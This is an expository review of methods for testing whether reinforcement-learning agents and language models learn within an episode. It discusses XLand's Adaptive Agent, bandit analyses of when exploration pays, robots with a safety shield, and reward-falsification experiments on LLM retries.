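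To build an ideal observer, a tester needs to know every task the environment can generate and how likely each one is. The calculation may still be too long to carry out. In *Alchemy*, the calculation stops at the end of the trial. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) uses a version of the game in which the exact reference predictor is tractable only if the potions' effects are deterministic. The paper trains a network to stand in for this predictor.

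Simple bandits meet these conditions, and Wang and colleagues designed Alchemy to meet them with a more interesting structure. A collection of Atari games doesn't meet them, because nobody can write down the process that generated it. It is hard even to be sure that experience with one game should help with the next, so testers have to use rougher references, such as human players' scores.

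## XLand: held-out tasks and repeated trials

Alchemy is a single game whose designers could list every form it takes. XLand, another DeepMind environment, generates too many different games to calculate an ideal observer for all of them. Its developers instead tested their agents on unseen games, and later added repeated trials and human players. Only the repeated trials gave good evidence of learning within an episode.

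### Searching without a second trial

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play XLand games they had never encountered. DeepMind's public announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), contrasts these agents with AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go but had to train separately on each.

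An XLand world is a small landscape of floors and ramps, with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. The agent sees it from a first-person view and receives its goal in symbols, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Up to two other players may help or get in the way. An episode is a single trial of 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns 1 point for every step on which its goal is met. Its policy never receives these points, so the agent has to judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded.

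The researchers tested the agents on 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven different co-players, and on 42 games they designed by hand. The final agent scored at least one point in 95 percent of the generated tasks, and the rest were impossible even for a person. This is a strong result for general skill, but one score per game can't show whether the agent improved while playing.

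The evidence for trial and error comes from watching the agent. In one test game, it had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. The agent brought the cubes together, then repeatedly looked at the result and rearranged them. After about 50 seconds it found the right arrangement, with the purple cube in the middle, and left it alone. In another game, the goal was on an upper floor with no ramp leading up to it. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up.

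Stooke and colleagues present these as case studies, in which they follow a recorded run alongside the agent's estimate of its future reward. They suggest that experimenting may be a fallback for games the agent can't solve by understanding them. But a fixed policy could produce the same behaviour. An agent can follow the rule "move the cubes until the scene matches the goal, then stop" from its current view, without remembering any earlier arrangement. Suppose there are three arrangements to try, one for each cube in the middle. An agent that remembers its failures needs two tries on average, and one that picks at random every time needs three, so a single recording isn't enough to distinguish them.

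Training may also have encouraged the habit directly. The first two generations of agents earned reward for meeting a goal and then for undoing it, which pushed them to keep changing their surroundings.

The aim in 2021 was to train an agent that does well on a new game straight away. Any learning within the episode would therefore count as unplanned adaptation in the sense used here, but the case studies can't establish that any occurred. A better test would be to put the cubes back where they started, leave the agent's memory intact and check whether it builds the right arrangement at once.

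### Rules the agent has to discover

DeepMind built its next agent around this kind of repetition. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes the Adaptive Agent and an extended environment, XLand 2.0. As with RL², the developers designed the training so that the agent would learn within the episode.

The main addition is a set of production rules, which make objects appear and disappear. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and be replaced by a purple cube. The game can show the agent a rule in full, or hide all of it, one of its objects, or the relation that triggers it.

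To generate a game, a program first picks a goal, such as holding a particular object. It then adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger to produce the objects it needs. It also adds up to ten distracting objects and some dead-end rules, which use up objects and produce nothing useful. Triggering a dead-end rule can make the game unsolvable until the next trial, so combining objects at random is a poor strategy, and it helps to remember which combinations to avoid.

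Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, depending on the game, and starts from the same arrangement, except that the agent may face a different direction. In training, an episode contained one to six trials of the same game, and the agent kept its memory between them. Unlike the 2021 policies, the agent also received its last reward and the number of trials left as inputs.

The single-player version trained for 100 billion steps over about four weeks, after a week spent training a smaller network to teach it. Another program chose the training games, favouring those where the agent still predicted its reward poorly in the last trial. Choosing games by the errors in earlier trials worked less well, probably because an agent makes such errors anyway while exploring.

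### What a per-trial curve can separate

Bauer and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 held-out games from the same generator, in landscapes it hadn't seen. They also designed 58 probe tasks by hand, 30 for one player and 28 for two. The test episodes had 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials, while those in training had at most six.

In one probe task, picking up the right one of three spheres produces the object the player needs. The player has ten seconds in each trial, enough to reach only one sphere, and the right sphere is the same in every trial. The table gives the calculated probability of success for three kinds of player, assuming each sphere is equally likely to be the right one.

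| Trial | Remembers nothing | Remembers successes only | Remembers successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

All three players are equally good at finding a sphere, walking to it and picking it up, so they score the same in trial 1. A clumsier player who remembered everything would start lower but still improve. The trial 1 score therefore mostly reflects the skill a player starts with, and the rise in later trials reflects what it learns from playing.

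To measure this rise, the researchers ran separate episodes for each number of trials and counted only the reward from the last trial. Every point on the curve therefore comes from a last trial, so the rise can't come from agents behaving differently when they know that no trials remain. The starting arrangement, goal and time limit are also the same. Apart from chance and the direction it faces, an agent in its eighth trial differs from one in a single-trial episode only in what it remembers.

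This gives the design a built-in version of the memory wipe OpenAI used on its robot hand. Wiping the Adaptive Agent's memory between trials would put it almost exactly back in the situation of trial 1, with no half-turned cube to complicate the comparison. Trials also end only when the time is up, so hard games can't drop out of the average, as hard cases did when the robot hand dropped the cube.

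The trial 1 score still doesn't fully separate skill from learning. An agent may discover a rule and use it within the first trial, as good players do in Alchemy, and this learning raises the score. The score can also reflect a habit that happens to suit the game. Two of the probe tasks have the same layout, with a yellow cube down the right-hand path and a black cube down the left. The agent did worse in early trials when the goal was the yellow cube. The researchers suspect that training had given it a preference for black cubes or for going left. A tester who used only the black-cube version would have mistaken this preference for skill.

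The rise also doesn't show whether the agent has worked out a hidden rule or just learned where things are. Some probe tasks come in two versions, one with the rules hidden and one with all of them visible. A player can learn the layout in both versions, so a larger rise in the hidden version would suggest that the agent had learned the rules.

### Improvement on most games, and some failures

The reward available differs from game to game, so Bauer and colleagues divided each result by the best last-trial reward that the same agent achieved after further training on the test games. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well after a few trials with frozen weights as it did after the extra training, which may still fall short of perfect play.

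With more trials, the agent's score rose across more than 80 percent of the 1,000 test games. The largest gain came between one trial and two, and the agent kept improving up to 13 trials, more than twice as many as it had trained with. The 80 percent figure comes from ranked scores, which can hide games where the agent got worse. For example, if the score on one game rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and the score on another falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the ranked scores go from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.9. The score at each rank improves even though the agent got worse at the second game.

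For comparison, the researchers trained another agent only on episodes with a single trial. It did no better in a first trial than the Adaptive Agent, so training for repeated trials hadn't reduced the Adaptive Agent's general skill.

In one probe task, the player has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates it from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects that the player needs. With one or two trials, the agent tried different combinations and found either the solution or the dead end. With more trials, it went to the right objects and combined them more quickly. By the eighth trial, its reward was close to that of the agent with extra training.

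The agent did not spend its first trial exploring, even when it knew that seven more would follow, whereas a player of the eleven-armed machine gives up one pull for information. Its score in the first of eight trials was almost the same as its score when it had only one trial. Bauer and colleagues say this may be the best way to play these games. But they point out that training counted the reward from every trial and valued early rewards above later ones, which may have discouraged the agent from giving up points to explore.

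When two copies of the agent played together with a shared goal, their scores rose with more trials in almost 90 percent of the test games. They learned to divide the work in games such as one where they passed objects over a wall. Both copies were learning, so the rise can't be credited to either one alone.

The agent couldn't solve some games. In one, the player has to bring two objects together, but either object is destroyed if the player lifts or touches it. People could solve it by pushing the objects with a third one, but the agent couldn't. Games that call for such a tool are extremely rare in XLand, so the agent had hardly any practice with them.

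The researchers also tested whether the agent could learn from a demonstration in the first trial. The agent received all the usual inputs while an expert controlled its body, and then played the remaining trials itself. It had never trained this way, but across the probe tasks its median score was higher than without a demonstration. In a game with one hidden rule about matching colours, it triggered the right rule immediately after the demonstration. When the solution needed three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them.

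In the tool game, a successful human demonstration didn't help the agent, and it still couldn't solve the game after extra training on the probe tasks. So besides failing to find the solution, the agent couldn't use it after seeing it, just as Alchemy's V-MPO agent couldn't use the information from its own dips.

### A hundred human players

A score relative to the agent's own best doesn't show whether the agent learns quickly or slowly. For comparison, Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 people to play the 30 single-player probe tasks. Each person first completed 23 practice games to learn the controls and how XLand works.

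The researchers could reset the agent after a two-trial episode and then give it an eight-trial episode of the same game, but a person would remember the solution. Each player therefore attempted each task with only one number of trials (1, 2, 3, 5 or 8), which varied between tasks. Every point on the human curve thus comes from a different group of people. Technical problems such as lost internet connections ruined 3.4 percent of the 3,000 episodes, leaving at least 17 results, and an average of 19.3, for each combination of task and number of trials.

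People also carry general lessons from one game to the next. Each player had the tasks in a different order, with similar ones kept apart, which spread the carry-over evenly across tasks but didn't remove it. A person's first trial on the twentieth task may benefit from the previous 19, while the agent began every task with an empty memory.

Both the people and the agent improved with more trials, and on most tasks the agent improved at least as quickly as the people did, especially over the first few trials. This supports the claim in the paper's title that the agent adapts on a human timescale, meaning within a few minutes of play.

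The comparison between the agent and human players is weaker evidence about who plays better. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. To allow for this, the researchers also divided each curve by its own highest value. That makes the shapes easier to compare but hides any difference in level, since a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 looks the same as one from 0.4 to 0.8. Performance also depended on physical control. In one game, the player had to combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any of them off. The agent could solve a version with all the rules visible but the people couldn't, probably because it required careful handling.

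The comparison also doesn't account for prior experience. The people had 23 practice games and a lifetime of handling objects, while the agent had more than a century of simulated play, nearly all of it in games made from the same parts as the test.

### Retraining with a different memory

The Adaptive Agent's network is a transformer, like V-MPO's in Alchemy, so it can access its past directly. To test how much this matters, Bauer and colleagues trained three networks with 76 million weights each: the transformer, a plain recurrent network with only a hidden state, and a recurrent network that could also access 64 stored snapshots of its own activity, taken every eighth step.

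The transformer did best, and the recurrent network with snapshots came close. The researchers conclude that the plain recurrent network can't adapt in these games. For this comparison, they trained each design only once, which is normally weak evidence. But when they trained one version of the agent five times from different starting weights, the standard deviation of the median score was at most 0.04, much smaller than the differences they report between designs.

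They also trained transformers with theoretical memory lengths from 600 to 4,200 steps. A six-layer network that stores its last 300 steps of activity can in theory receive information from 1,800 steps back, because the stored activity already reflects earlier steps. Longer memories gave higher scores, mainly in episodes with several trials.

Surprisingly, this was still true when the whole episode should have fitted into a shorter memory. Five of the longest trials take 1,500 steps in total, but networks with a reach of more than 1,800 steps still did better. This is probably because 300 stored steps cover only one of the longest trials directly. Information from earlier steps is available only indirectly, through the stored activity, and seems to be harder for the network to use.

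All these comparisons involve separately trained networks, so they show what a network with a certain memory can learn to do. A memory wipe or a cut instead shows what a trained agent relies on. The two kinds of test can give very different answers, as they do in the game with three spheres.

Suppose a trained agent remembers every trial and chooses at random among the spheres it hasn't tried. If a tester then limits its memory to the previous trial, after two failures it no longer knows which sphere it tried first and may pick that one again. A new agent trained with only a one-trial memory can learn to try the spheres in a fixed order, such as left to right, because it can work out which sphere comes next from the last failure alone.

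| Trial | Finished agent, full memory | Same agent, memory cut to one trial | New agent trained with one-trial memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

A tester who only retrained would conclude that older trials don't matter, even though the first agent used them. The blind navigation agents showed the same difference between retraining and cutting.

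Retraining can also mislead in the other direction, since a network may score badly only because it is hard to train. When Bauer and colleagues trained a large transformer from scratch, it did much worse than one less than a tenth of its size. It did better when it spent its first 4 billion steps learning from the smaller one. The plain recurrent network's failure could have a similar cause, so it doesn't prove that such a memory is too small for the task.

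A further experiment varied both memory length and the number of trials per training episode. Agents trained on up to six trials per episode stopped improving after about 13 trials. Training on up to 24 improved performance on later trials, and quadrupling the memory length then improved it further. The longer memory did not help agents trained on short episodes, which had never learned to use it. The researchers take this as evidence that the agent draws on many earlier trials, not just the previous one. That is plausible, but shortening the trained agent's memory would test it directly.

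### How far "held-out" reaches

None of the 1,000 test games appeared in training, but the same program generated both the training and test games. XLand 2.0 has four shapes, three colours and a handful of relations, such as "near", "touching" and "holding". These combine into several hundred possible triggers for a rule, and the hidden rules in the test games draw on the same triggers as the rules in training. The larger training pool contained 500,000 games with at least one rule each, so a typical trigger would have appeared hundreds of times.

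Finding out which rule applies is still within-episode adaptation, as it is with the two-armed machine. But success on these games doesn't show that the agent could work out a kind of rule it had never met, such as one that depends on the order of events or on how long two objects have been touching.

Excluding exact copies is also a weak form of holding out, because a test game may differ from a training game only in the colour of one object. Stooke and colleagues defined the distance between two goals as the share of possible situations in which one gives a reward and the other doesn't. They used distances between games and between worlds to keep tasks very similar to the test tasks out of a separate set that guided training. With a similar measure for rules, a tester could plot the improvement between trials against the distance to the nearest training game. If the improvement disappeared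 as the distance grew, the agent would be relying on close resemblance to training games.

Networks trained on 25 billion combinations of world and game scored higher on the test games than same-sized networks trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network. This is indirect evidence that, even with 200 million training tasks, some of what a network learned was too specific to carry over to the test games.

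The hand-made probe tasks differ more from the training games than the generated test games do, and the agent's failure with the pushing tool suggests a limit to its adaptation. However, the developers used scores on the probe tasks to choose the training settings for their best agent. The agent never trained on these tasks, but settings that suited them were more likely to be selected. The generated test games don't have this problem. A cleaner design would add a second set of hand-made tasks that nobody looks at until the agent is finished.

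### Per-trial results in newer work

Some more recent work on meta-reinforcement learning also reports how performance changes with experience. LocoFormer's developers gave robots different amounts of time to adapt and then scored a separate run, much as DeepMind had scored the last trial. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) plots a new agent's return trial by trial, though it swaps the words "trial" and "episode", as Duan and colleagues do. The agent's memory includes a small network that changes its own weights during each trial, and the agent carries a summary of each trial into the next.

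In one test by Najar and colleagues, a simulated running robot has to find out how fast it should run. Its reward starts high and stays high across trials. They think the agent works out the right speed during the first trial, in which case comparing trials would again fail to reveal the learning. A plot of reward within that trial would help to check this. They also show the agent's paths in trials 1, 2, 5 and 10 of a maze that gives a reward only at the goal, and the agent revisits less ground as the episode goes on. The paths can give evidence of memory even before the agent finds the goal, when its score is zero however well it remembers where it has looked.

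They also test robot arms on two levels of unfamiliarity and report the results separately. The first level uses new versions of training tasks, such as a known task with the target in a new place. The second uses families of tasks that the agent has never met, and the agent succeeds more than half of the time. Reporting them separately answers part of the objection to XLand's generated tests. But in the tests with new families, the agent receives the target's position as an input, so it could succeed on the first attempt through general skill. The success rate would be evidence of adaptation only if it rose from one trial to the next.

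## When training produces agents that do not adapt

An agent that explores gives up some reward now for information it can use later. In XLand, an agent could reuse a discovery in every remaining trial, but in other settings the episode ends before the information gained can make up for the reward lost. Training can then produce an agent that never explores, even if it has a memory and its task is uncertain. Lange and Sprekeler calculated when this happens in a two-armed bandit task, and found that trained networks behaved much as the calculation predicts.

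### When exploring pays

One arm of the machine always pays 0. The other, the risky arm, has an average payout μ that stays fixed within an episode. Across episodes, μ follows a bell curve centred on −1 with standard deviation σₚ, so a large σₚ means that μ varies a lot between episodes. Individual payouts scatter around μ with standard deviation σₗ. When σₗ is large, a single pull gives little information about μ.

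The risky arm loses 1 per pull on average, so it is worth trying only to find out whether this episode's arm is a good one. Lange and Sprekeler consider an agent that pulls it n times, estimates μ, and then stays with whichever arm looks better. Over an episode of T pulls, its expected total reward is

−n + (T − n) × E[μ × P(μ̂ > 0 | μ)].

The first term is the average cost of exploring. The second is the reward from the remaining pulls. The agent's estimate of μ is μ̂, and it keeps pulling the risky arm only if this estimate is positive. E is an average over all the machines the agent could meet. The estimate combines the average payout so far, r̄, with what the agent knows about such machines in general:

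μ̂ = (−1/σₚ² + n × r̄/σₗ²) ÷ (1/σₚ² + n/σₗ²).

Suppose σₗ is 1 and the first two pulls of the risky arm give an average reward of 1. If σₚ is 2, the estimate is 0.78 and the agent should stay with the risky arm. If σₚ is 0.5, the estimate is −0.33 and the agent should go back to the safe arm, because good risky arms are then so rare that luck better explains the two rewards.

The table gives the expected total for episodes of 100 pulls with σₗ = 1.

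| Exploratory pulls | σₚ = 0.5 | σₚ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 30.9 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 32.9 |
| 3 | −3.0 | 32.7 |
| None needed, μ known from the start | 0.4 | 39.6 |

With σₚ = 0.5, the risky arm is better in only 2 percent of episodes. Even an agent that knew μ from the start would gain 0.4 per episode, less than the expected loss from one exploratory pull, so the best policy never pulls the risky arm. With σₚ = 2, the risky arm is better in 31 percent of episodes, and the best policy is to try it twice.

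Shortening the episode can reverse the second result. With only three pulls, one exploratory pull gives up 1 in reward and the other two recover 0.64 on average, so the agent should stay with the safe arm even though the machine's payoff is as uncertain as before. More noise has a similar effect. With σₗ = 20 and 100 pulls, exploring for any number of pulls under this plan loses reward, because the agent would need too many pulls to tell a good arm from a bad one.

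### Networks that learned not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler used the 2016 method to train 400 small recurrent networks on different combinations of σₚ and σₗ. They then froze the weights, tested the networks on machines whose risky arm always had an average payout of −1, and counted how often each network pulled that arm.

Some networks explored and then stopped, while others chose the safe arm from the start, and the boundary between the two groups roughly matched the formula. When the researchers made the training episodes longer, more combinations of σₚ and σₗ produced networks that explored. Networks in both groups met the three conditions that Botvinick says lead to a learned learning algorithm, so those conditions aren't sufficient to produce one.

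Counting exploratory pulls was a better test here than comparing scores, because the network that can't learn gets the higher score on the test machines. It never pulls the risky arm and so loses nothing, while a network that pulls it twice to explore loses about 2 points.

The networks also differed internally. In one network that learned, the hidden state settled into one of two patterns, depending on which arm was better. In one that didn't, the hidden state settled into a single pattern, and the network chose the safe arm even when the risky arm was better.

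In some settings, separate training runs on the same task ended in different strategies. Lange and Sprekeler warn against drawing conclusions from averages over such networks. If half of the networks make four exploratory pulls and half make none, the average is two, although no network makes two.

### The same maze with different training lengths

To see whether these results hold beyond slot machines, the researchers trained networks to move around a six-by-six grid with three invisible goals. The goal with the smallest reward was in the same square in every episode. The medium one could be in any of five squares, and the largest in any of eleven squares along the far edges. No goal moved during an episode. Whenever the agent reached a goal, it collected the reward and went back to the starting corner.

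Networks trained on short episodes walked to the small reward again and again. Those trained on longer episodes searched for the medium reward, and those trained on the longest also looked for the large one. The researchers show examples of networks trained on episodes of 10, 20 and 50 steps, all tested on episodes of 100 steps. The tasks and the type of network were the same, so the difference came from the length of the training episodes.

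The networks that explored showed good evidence of adapting within an episode. Once such a network had found the large reward, it returned by a shorter route than it had taken while searching. When too little time remained for another trip to a distant goal, it went to the small reward instead.

Internal activity also became more complex as the training episodes grew longer. The measure was the participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions in which the hidden state varies. The added complexity is weaker evidence of learning than the change of route, because an agent that visits more of the grid also receives more varied inputs.

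Lange and Sprekeler relate their results to the question of which animal behaviours are innate. They conclude that hard-coding a behaviour can be best even when adapting would be very useful, if the animal couldn't learn quickly enough to benefit in its remaining lifetime.

### When a fixed division of labour is enough

Training can also produce a fixed policy because the agents find a habit that makes adaptation unnecessary. Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022), in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, studied pairs of agents in a room with six landmarks. Some goals required the agents to reach one landmark, while others required them to split up and reach two. In the tests, both agents received the same goal.

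Most of the agents had no memory. Nisioti and colleagues also tried a recurrent network, expecting that an agent could infer where its partner was going from the partner's movements. The recurrent version scored lowest of all in the tests when the two agents had chosen their training goals independently, but it reached the maximum reward when they had always shared a goal in training. The researchers attribute the poor result to the many training episodes in which the two goals were incompatible, so that even good play could go unrewarded. They add that more tuning, such as a larger network, might have helped.

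Memory alone was therefore not enough, and the recurrent agents may have succeeded with shared goals without adapting. Among the agents without memory, pairs that trained on shared goals did well by specialising. For each pair of landmarks, an agent went to its preferred one in 92 percent of episodes, compared with 72 percent for agents that had chosen their goals independently. The recurrent agents could have learned the same habit, which would let them succeed without working out what their partners were doing.

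Another version gave the training algorithm, but not the agents' policies, access to both agents' goals and actions. These agents specialised less, and in recordings they adjusted more to each other during the episode. They still scored lower than the agents with a fixed division of labour, so a tester could not have used scores on this task to identify the more adaptive agents.

The type of memory may also affect whether an agent adapts. Najar and colleagues report that their agent with self-modifying memory generalised to unseen families of robot-arm tasks much better than an RL² agent, though general skill could also explain the difference.

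### Flat curves and short tests

A flat return curve may thus be the right result for the tasks an agent trained on. For example, a network trained with σₚ = 0.5 that always chooses the safe arm gets nothing on a machine whose risky arm gives a reward of 1, while a learner that tried the risky arm long enough would get nearly 1 per pull from then on. The tester can correctly conclude that the network doesn't adapt, but not that training failed or that this type of network can't learn, since the same type did learn when the machines varied more.

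To interpret a flat curve, a tester needs to know how much a learner could have gained in training. The tester can estimate this by comparing the score of an agent that knows the hidden information with that of the best available fixed policy. With σₚ = 0.5, the difference is 0.4 points per episode, too little to make any exploration worthwhile. In Alchemy, the oracle beat the random heuristic by 143 points, so learning was clearly worthwhile and V-MPO's flat potion use was a real failure.

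A test episode can also be too short to reveal an ability the agent has. Suppose one agent always walks to a small reward and earns 1 point per trip. Another spends ten trips searching without reward and then earns 3 points per trip.

| Trips in the test | Fixed policy | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 |

After ten trips, the learner has shown no improvement and looks like the worse agent. A longer test would correct this mistaken impression, and so would examining the learner's route, which avoids places it has already searched. But if the learner can tell how much time is left, it may not explore at all in a short test. Agents can take remaining time into account, as the grid agents do when they switch to the small reward near the end of an episode.

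Practical constraints often limit the length of training episodes. Lange and Sprekeler point out that developers who want a robot to adapt quickly, before it damages itself, have a reason to train it on short episodes, but short episodes make a fixed policy more likely. For language models, the limit can be how much text the model can take in. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes training on three attempts at each game so that the full record would fit in 32,768 tokens.

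### Beyond the trained length

An agent can also lose its ability to learn if an episode goes on for too long. In the grid world, reward per step fell as the test length moved further from the training length in either direction. However, the Adaptive Agent kept improving for 13 trials after training on at most six.

In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to find a hidden goal while avoiding hidden obstacles. An agent received a reward for reaching the goal and a cost for hitting obstacles. Before each move, a safety check estimated the future cost of each possible action and lowered the probability of those likely to exceed the trial's cost limit. All weights were frozen, so the agent could learn where the goal and obstacles were only from its record of earlier steps.

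In a simple grid version, the researchers compared agents trained on records of 300 steps (about 10 trials) with agents trained on records of 1,500 steps (about 50 trials). Both kinds of agent could use their last 1,500 steps in the test.

| Training record | Return, trial 10 | Cost, trial 10 | Return, trial 50 | Cost, trial 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 0.834 | 1.148 | 0.532 | 4.664 |
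| 1,500 steps | 0.751 | 2.384 | 0.980 | 0.617 |

The agent with the shorter training record was better at trial 10 and much worse at trial 50. It probably declined because its record had grown longer than any in its training. A test of either length alone would have given a misleading ranking.

That explanation doesn't work for a second experiment, which used two simulated robots called Point and Car. The robots had trained on records of 1,500 steps, enough for about 20 trials, and the researchers then ran them for 100 trials with no further training. The robots received at most their last 1,500 steps, so the record never exceeded the length used in training.

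| Trial | Point, return | Point, cost | Car, return | Car, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.642 | 1.736 | 0.911 | 1.445 |
| 50 | not given | not given | 0.039 | 0.203 |
| 100 | 0.339 | 11.546 | 0.045 | 2.343 |

Point's return fell by almost half, and its cost was more than six times as high. Car did even worse. In the paper's main tests, it had passed a return of 0.9 by the fifth trial, but here it was earning almost nothing by the fiftieth. A tester who stopped at trial 20 would have concluded that Car was learning successfully, even though its last 50 trials showed no sign of learning. Car's cost was also lower at trial 50 than at trial 20, perhaps because the robot was making so little progress, so a tester who measured only cost would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement in safety.

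Results like these are hard to compare unless researchers describe how the memory works. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that a longer context is not automatically better. It recommends that papers report the size of the context window, when the memory is reset and whether it persists from one trial to the next.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that keeping the record within its trained length isn't enough to sustain performance, but they don't identify the cause. The contents of the record may have become too different from those seen in training. After trial 20, the robot's first attempts begin to drop out of the record, and if training records usually included such attempts, the network may not be able to use a record without them. Failures could also lead to more failures, because each bad trial enters the record and pushes out an older,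 better one.

A tester could save the robot's record at trial 20 and restore it at trial 100 of the same task. If the return recovered, the contents of the later record would be the cause of the drop. The tester could also wipe the memory at trial 100. A wipe normally makes a learner worse, but here the robot might improve over the next few trials as it relearned the task.

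## Language-model agents: rising scores with true, false and missing rewards

Developers often let a language model retry a task with a record of its earlier attempts and their rewards in its context window, without changing its weights. A higher score doesn't by itself show that the model has learned about its surroundings from the record. The record can help in other ways, and some measures of success rise even when the record has no effect. Testers can check for the first problem by falsifying the rewards in the record, and for the second by letting the same model retry without a record.

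### Falsifying the rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested robots with hidden obstacles, used the simplest form of this set-up in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. After each attempt, a program adds the attempt and its reward to the text that the model reads before the next one. In this report's terms, each attempt is a trial, and the series of attempts at one task is an episode.

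Two of their three task sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, require a short Python program, and the reward is the share of automatic tests it passes. The third, ScienceWorld, is a text game in which the model carries out school science tasks by typing commands. The researchers took 40 tasks from each set and gave a fairly small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, 50 attempts at each programming task and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. In the programming tasks, they showed it at most ten earlier attempts at a time, chosen at random.

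The researchers compared true rewards with flipped rewards (0.9 became 0.1), random draws from typical rewards, and omitted rewards. Another model had no record at all.

Such changes would greatly lower a learner's score on the two-armed machine. By its fourth pull, the Bayesian learner earns 0.88 with true rewards. It would earn 0.50 with random or missing rewards, and 0.12 with flipped ones because it would settle on the worse arm.

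The language model's scores hardly changed when rewards were false or missing. With true rewards, it clearly beat the model without a record on all three sets. Random and missing rewards gave almost the same improvement curve. Flipped rewards lowered the programming scores slightly, but the scores stayed well above those of the model without a record.

None of the differences between true rewards and random or missing ones was statistically significant. On MBPP+, for example, the final score was 0.028 higher with true rewards than with random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A moderate effect is still possible, since the 95 percent confidence intervals for the programming tasks extend as far as 0.13 in favour of true rewards.

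Whether an improvement without rewards counts as within-episode adaptation depends on the task. In ScienceWorld, the record still shows what happened after each command, so the model can learn about its environment without seeing a score, just as a navigation agent can remember a wall without being rewarded for it. In the programming tasks, the reward is the only information the environment returns, so without it the record contains only the model's own programs. Rereading them may help the model but gives it no new information about the environment.

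### Fourteen pairs out of 360

In the first experiment, altered rewards could also change the model's next attempts, and so the contents of its record. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they gave the model the same five earlier attempts in every condition and changed only the rewards. They tested six models on 30 tasks from each programming set, giving 360 task-model pairs.

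| Class | Result with true rewards | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-sensitive | Better than no record, and better than both random and flipped rewards | 14 |
| Reward-agnostic | Better than no record, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well | 133 |
| No improvement | No better than no record | 213 |

The researchers conclude that the content of the rewards has little direct influence when memory is fixed. But the classification counts ties against reward sensitivity. Suppose a model solves a task 80 percent of the time without a record, 100 percent with true or random rewards, and 50 percent with flipped rewards. This model-task pair is classified as reward-agnostic because true and random rewards tie, even though flipped rewards halved the score.

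Chance alone should have produced more than 14 reward-sensitive pairs if ties were rare. If rewards had no effect, the scores with true, random and flipped rewards would differ only by chance, and each would be the highest in a third of cases. That would make 49 of the 147 improved pairs reward-sensitive. The expected number is higher still because a pair counted as improved only if its true-reward score beat its score without a record. If the record also had no effect, the expected number would be about 74.

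So unless true rewards did harm, most pairs must have been tied. If at least a third of the untied pairs were reward-sensitive, at most about 42 were untied and at least about 105 were tied. A tie may mean that the reward made no difference, or that the task was too easy for a difference to show. The count of 14 is therefore probably too low for the number of pairs in which rewards mattered, but the true number could still be small.

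When the researchers applied the same classes to the first experiment, half of the improved MBPP+ tasks were classed as reward-sensitive. Chance alone could produce a share of a third to a half if ties were rare, so this is weak evidence that rewards mattered. Both results would be easier to interpret if the researchers reported ties separately and left out tasks that a model always solves or always fails.

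### What the model copies

A more sensitive test is whether rewards affect which earlier attempts the model repeats. Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B a record of ten programs, had it write 500 more per condition, and counted how often it reproduced the worst or the best program in the record.

| What the model saw | Repeated the worst | Repeated the best |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.7% | 1.1% |
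| Ten programs without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten programs with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this program's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

True rewards made the model repeat the best program more often and the worst one less often, and flipping the reward reversed both effects. But even when the model was shown the worst program's low reward, it produced that program more than three times as often as it did without a record.

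The researchers estimated the effect of the reward at about 14 percent of the effect of showing the program at all. This figure compares a flipped reward with no reward, using the probability that the model assigns to the worst program. Comparing a flipped reward with a true one gives 27 percent. For the best program, the true reward raised the repetition rate by 1.2 percentage points, more than the 0.7 points gained from showing the program without a reward. How weak the effect looks therefore depends partly on which comparison is used.

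Moving the best program to the end of the record had a larger effect, raising the rate at which the model repeated it from 3 percent to over 13 percent. Telling the model not to imitate earlier failures and to try something different had almost no effect, and about 30 percent of its programs still matched one in the record.

### Damaged records

Kwon and colleagues also damaged the attempts themselves by shuffling the middle steps, splicing pieces of different attempts together, or inserting a random fragment that stopped a program from running. The table gives the average score with ten attempts in the record. ScienceWorld scores can be negative because a serious mistake can subtract 100 points.

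| Record | MBPP+ programs | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Real attempts from an earlier run | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| Shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| Spliced | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| Random fragment inserted | 0.242 | not tested |
| Attempts at another task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random code or random valid actions | 0.102 | −68.2 |

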